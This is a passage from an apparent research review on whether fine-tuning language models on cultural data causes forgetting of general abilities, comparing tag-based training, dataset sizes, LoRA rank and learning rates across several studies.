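| BLEnD | 32.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| BBQ | 67.0 | 67.0 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| MGSM | 60.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Global-MMLU-Lite | 53.5 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

Training Tiny Aya Global on the cultural examples in Dolci raised its NormAd score by 0.2 points but lowered its BLEnD score by 0.8 and its maths score by 5.0. Sahu and colleagues attribute the drop in maths to cultural adaptation. But the drop left the model with the same maths score as the base model trained on all of Dolci, including its maths problems. Tiny Aya Global had scored higher because it was trained on a larger and better mix of data, and further training on any part of Dolci might have lowered its score. Training it on a random sample of Dolci of the same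 size would show whether the choice of cultural examples caused the drop.

### How the tags work

A tag is a short label in the text. For a request to write a formal email to a boss in Korea, the tags give the task (writing), the kind of culture (dynamics, because it concerns how people behave) and the place (Korea). The training program puts the tags after the request and again before the answer. It then deletes all the tags from the request in half of the examples, and also drops about half of each example's tags at random.

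The model therefore often has to write the tags without having seen them, which trains it to work out the type of request and the relevant country before it answers. Users don't need to supply any tags. The data also stays as broad as before, which removes the usual reason for forgetting.

Compared with plain training, the tags added 8.0 points on NormAd, 6.0 on BBQ and 2.3 on Global-MMLU-Lite. They lowered the BLEnD score by a point, which isn't surprising because tags add no facts about what people eat or do at weekends. The average MGSM score didn't change, but results again differed by language. Accuracy fell by 12 points in Spanish and 7 in Swahili, and rose by 8 to 9 points in Japanese and Chinese.

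The two experiments start from different models, so their gains are not comparable. The tagged model beat Tiny Aya Global only on NormAd and was 20 points behind it on BBQ. So the tags improved a fairly weak model without making it worse at maths, but it is unknown whether they would help a strong one.

The gain on NormAd also depends on the prompt. Sahu and colleagues ran the test in English and in many languages, and had the model either answer immediately or reason first. The table shows the change in points.

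| Set-up | Cultural examples | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| English, answering at once | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| English, reasoning first | +1.2 | −3.7 |
| Many languages, answering at once | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Many languages, reasoning first | +0.4 | −3.9 |

Their main results use the third row, where the tags did best of the four and the cultural examples did worst. Averaged over all four rows, the cultural examples added 1.3 points and the tags added 0.8. Writing the tags may act as brief reasoning, which would help a model that otherwise answers immediately but interfere with one that already reasons. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be noise.

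### Why some researchers find no loss

Other groups report that cultural training did not reduce general ability. *CultureLLM* (2024) describes versions of GPT-3.5 that did as well as the original on most of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and on GSM8K, a maths test. *CulturePark* (2024) also reports an improvement on BIG-Bench Hard. Both papers suggest that cultural data may help with general reasoning. The model that Zeng and colleagues trained on C-Mining's data kept its score on Global-MMLU-Lite.

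The datasets differ most obviously in size. CultureLLM used 50 survey questions and at most 1,000 generated variants per model, and cultural scores fell beyond 500. C-Mining has 50,000 examples, and CultureInstruct has 430,000, not counting the public datasets. More data means more updates to the original model. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that forgetting tends to get worse with longer training. Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting when chat models were trained further on small datasets, but mixed results with large ones.

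The choice of test also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Tiny Aya Global lost 1.6 points on Global-MMLU-Lite after fine-tuning on 474,800 cultural examples, while C-Mining's model showed no loss on the same test. The learning rates were similar (0.000025 for Tiny Aya and 0.00002 for C-Mining), but C-Mining's model was at least twice as large, which may have prevented a loss.

Small tests can also miss small losses. The CultureLLM and CulturePark papers both used 100 questions from each of 21 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The standard error is about 5 points for one task and about 1 point for the average across tasks, so a loss like Llama-3.1 8B's on HellaSwag could easily go unnoticed. General exams can hide a loss in science too, because they include history and other humanities, where cultural training might raise scores.

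Adapter rank is a less convincing explanation. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports that higher ranks cause more forgetting, and that in maths a rank-256 adapter forgot nearly as much as a fully fine-tuned model. Pham and colleagues used rank 256 for their smaller models. But *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports almost the same forgetting for ranks from 1 to 32 when the old and new tasks had little in common, although the results were less similar across ranks on real benchmarks.

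The rank that a researcher sets is also a poor guide to how much of an adapter the training uses. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured this with the effective rank,

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the adapter's total change that lies along its *i*-th independent direction. An adapter with a nominal rank of 896 had an effective rank of only 361, and the unused share grew as the nominal rank rose. When they rewarded the adapter for spreading its changes more evenly, the model learned the new material slightly better and forgot less. If this holds for cultural data, a high rank need not mean more forgetting. Sawada and Goyal also found that the adapters that forgot least had mostly learned little, so a report of no loss means more when the cultural gain is large.

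CultureInstruct's own results don't show a clear effect of adapter rank either. The two large models used adapters of rank 128, half the rank used for the small models, and lost 2.1 points on average, while the small models lost 2.6. The difference is small, and model size could explain it, since Harmon and colleagues found that larger models generally forget less.

The learning rate may matter more than LoRA's rank. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA usually forgets less than training all the weights but can forget more when the learning rate is high. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reverse problem, in which general training reduces cultural ability. When a Gemma model was trained on two general language tasks, its cultural scores hardly changed at a learning rate of 0.00001 but fell at 0.00005. Pham and colleagues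 give no learning rate for their models, so it is unclear whether a lower rate would have avoided the losses.

Mixing in general data can't explain the reports of no loss in general ability, because neither CultureLLM nor C-Mining relied on it. The best guess is that they used less data and, in CultureLLM's case, a test too small to detect a minor loss. Training separate copies of one model on 1,000, 50,000 and 430,000 examples from CultureInstruct, with the same settings and tests, could check this.

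### Abilities that the tests leave out

CultureInstruct's three general tests are all multiple-choice and in English, and they don't cover the abilities whose loss users might notice first. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on particular tasks lowered general scores by 33.2 points on average, with losses in following instructions and in understanding other languages. In one of its tests, a model must solve a maths problem while obeying a further condition, such as writing only in lowercase, so a model that can still do the maths fails if it ignores the condition.

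Fine-tuning on a dataset entirely in English poses a particular risk to a model's ability in other languages. According to *A Deafening Silence* (2026), much of the forgetting occurs in the weights that set the probability of each output token, and mainly for tokens that are rare in the new data. In English cultural data, those would include nearly all Thai and Arabic tokens. LoRA normally leaves these weights frozen, which should give some protection, but when the researchers trained them alongside an adapter, forgetting increased 23-fold. Pham and colleagues don't specify which layers they trained. Their only test in another language, the Arabic test for Western bias, compares the probabilities of names, so it can't show whether a model still writes good Arabic.
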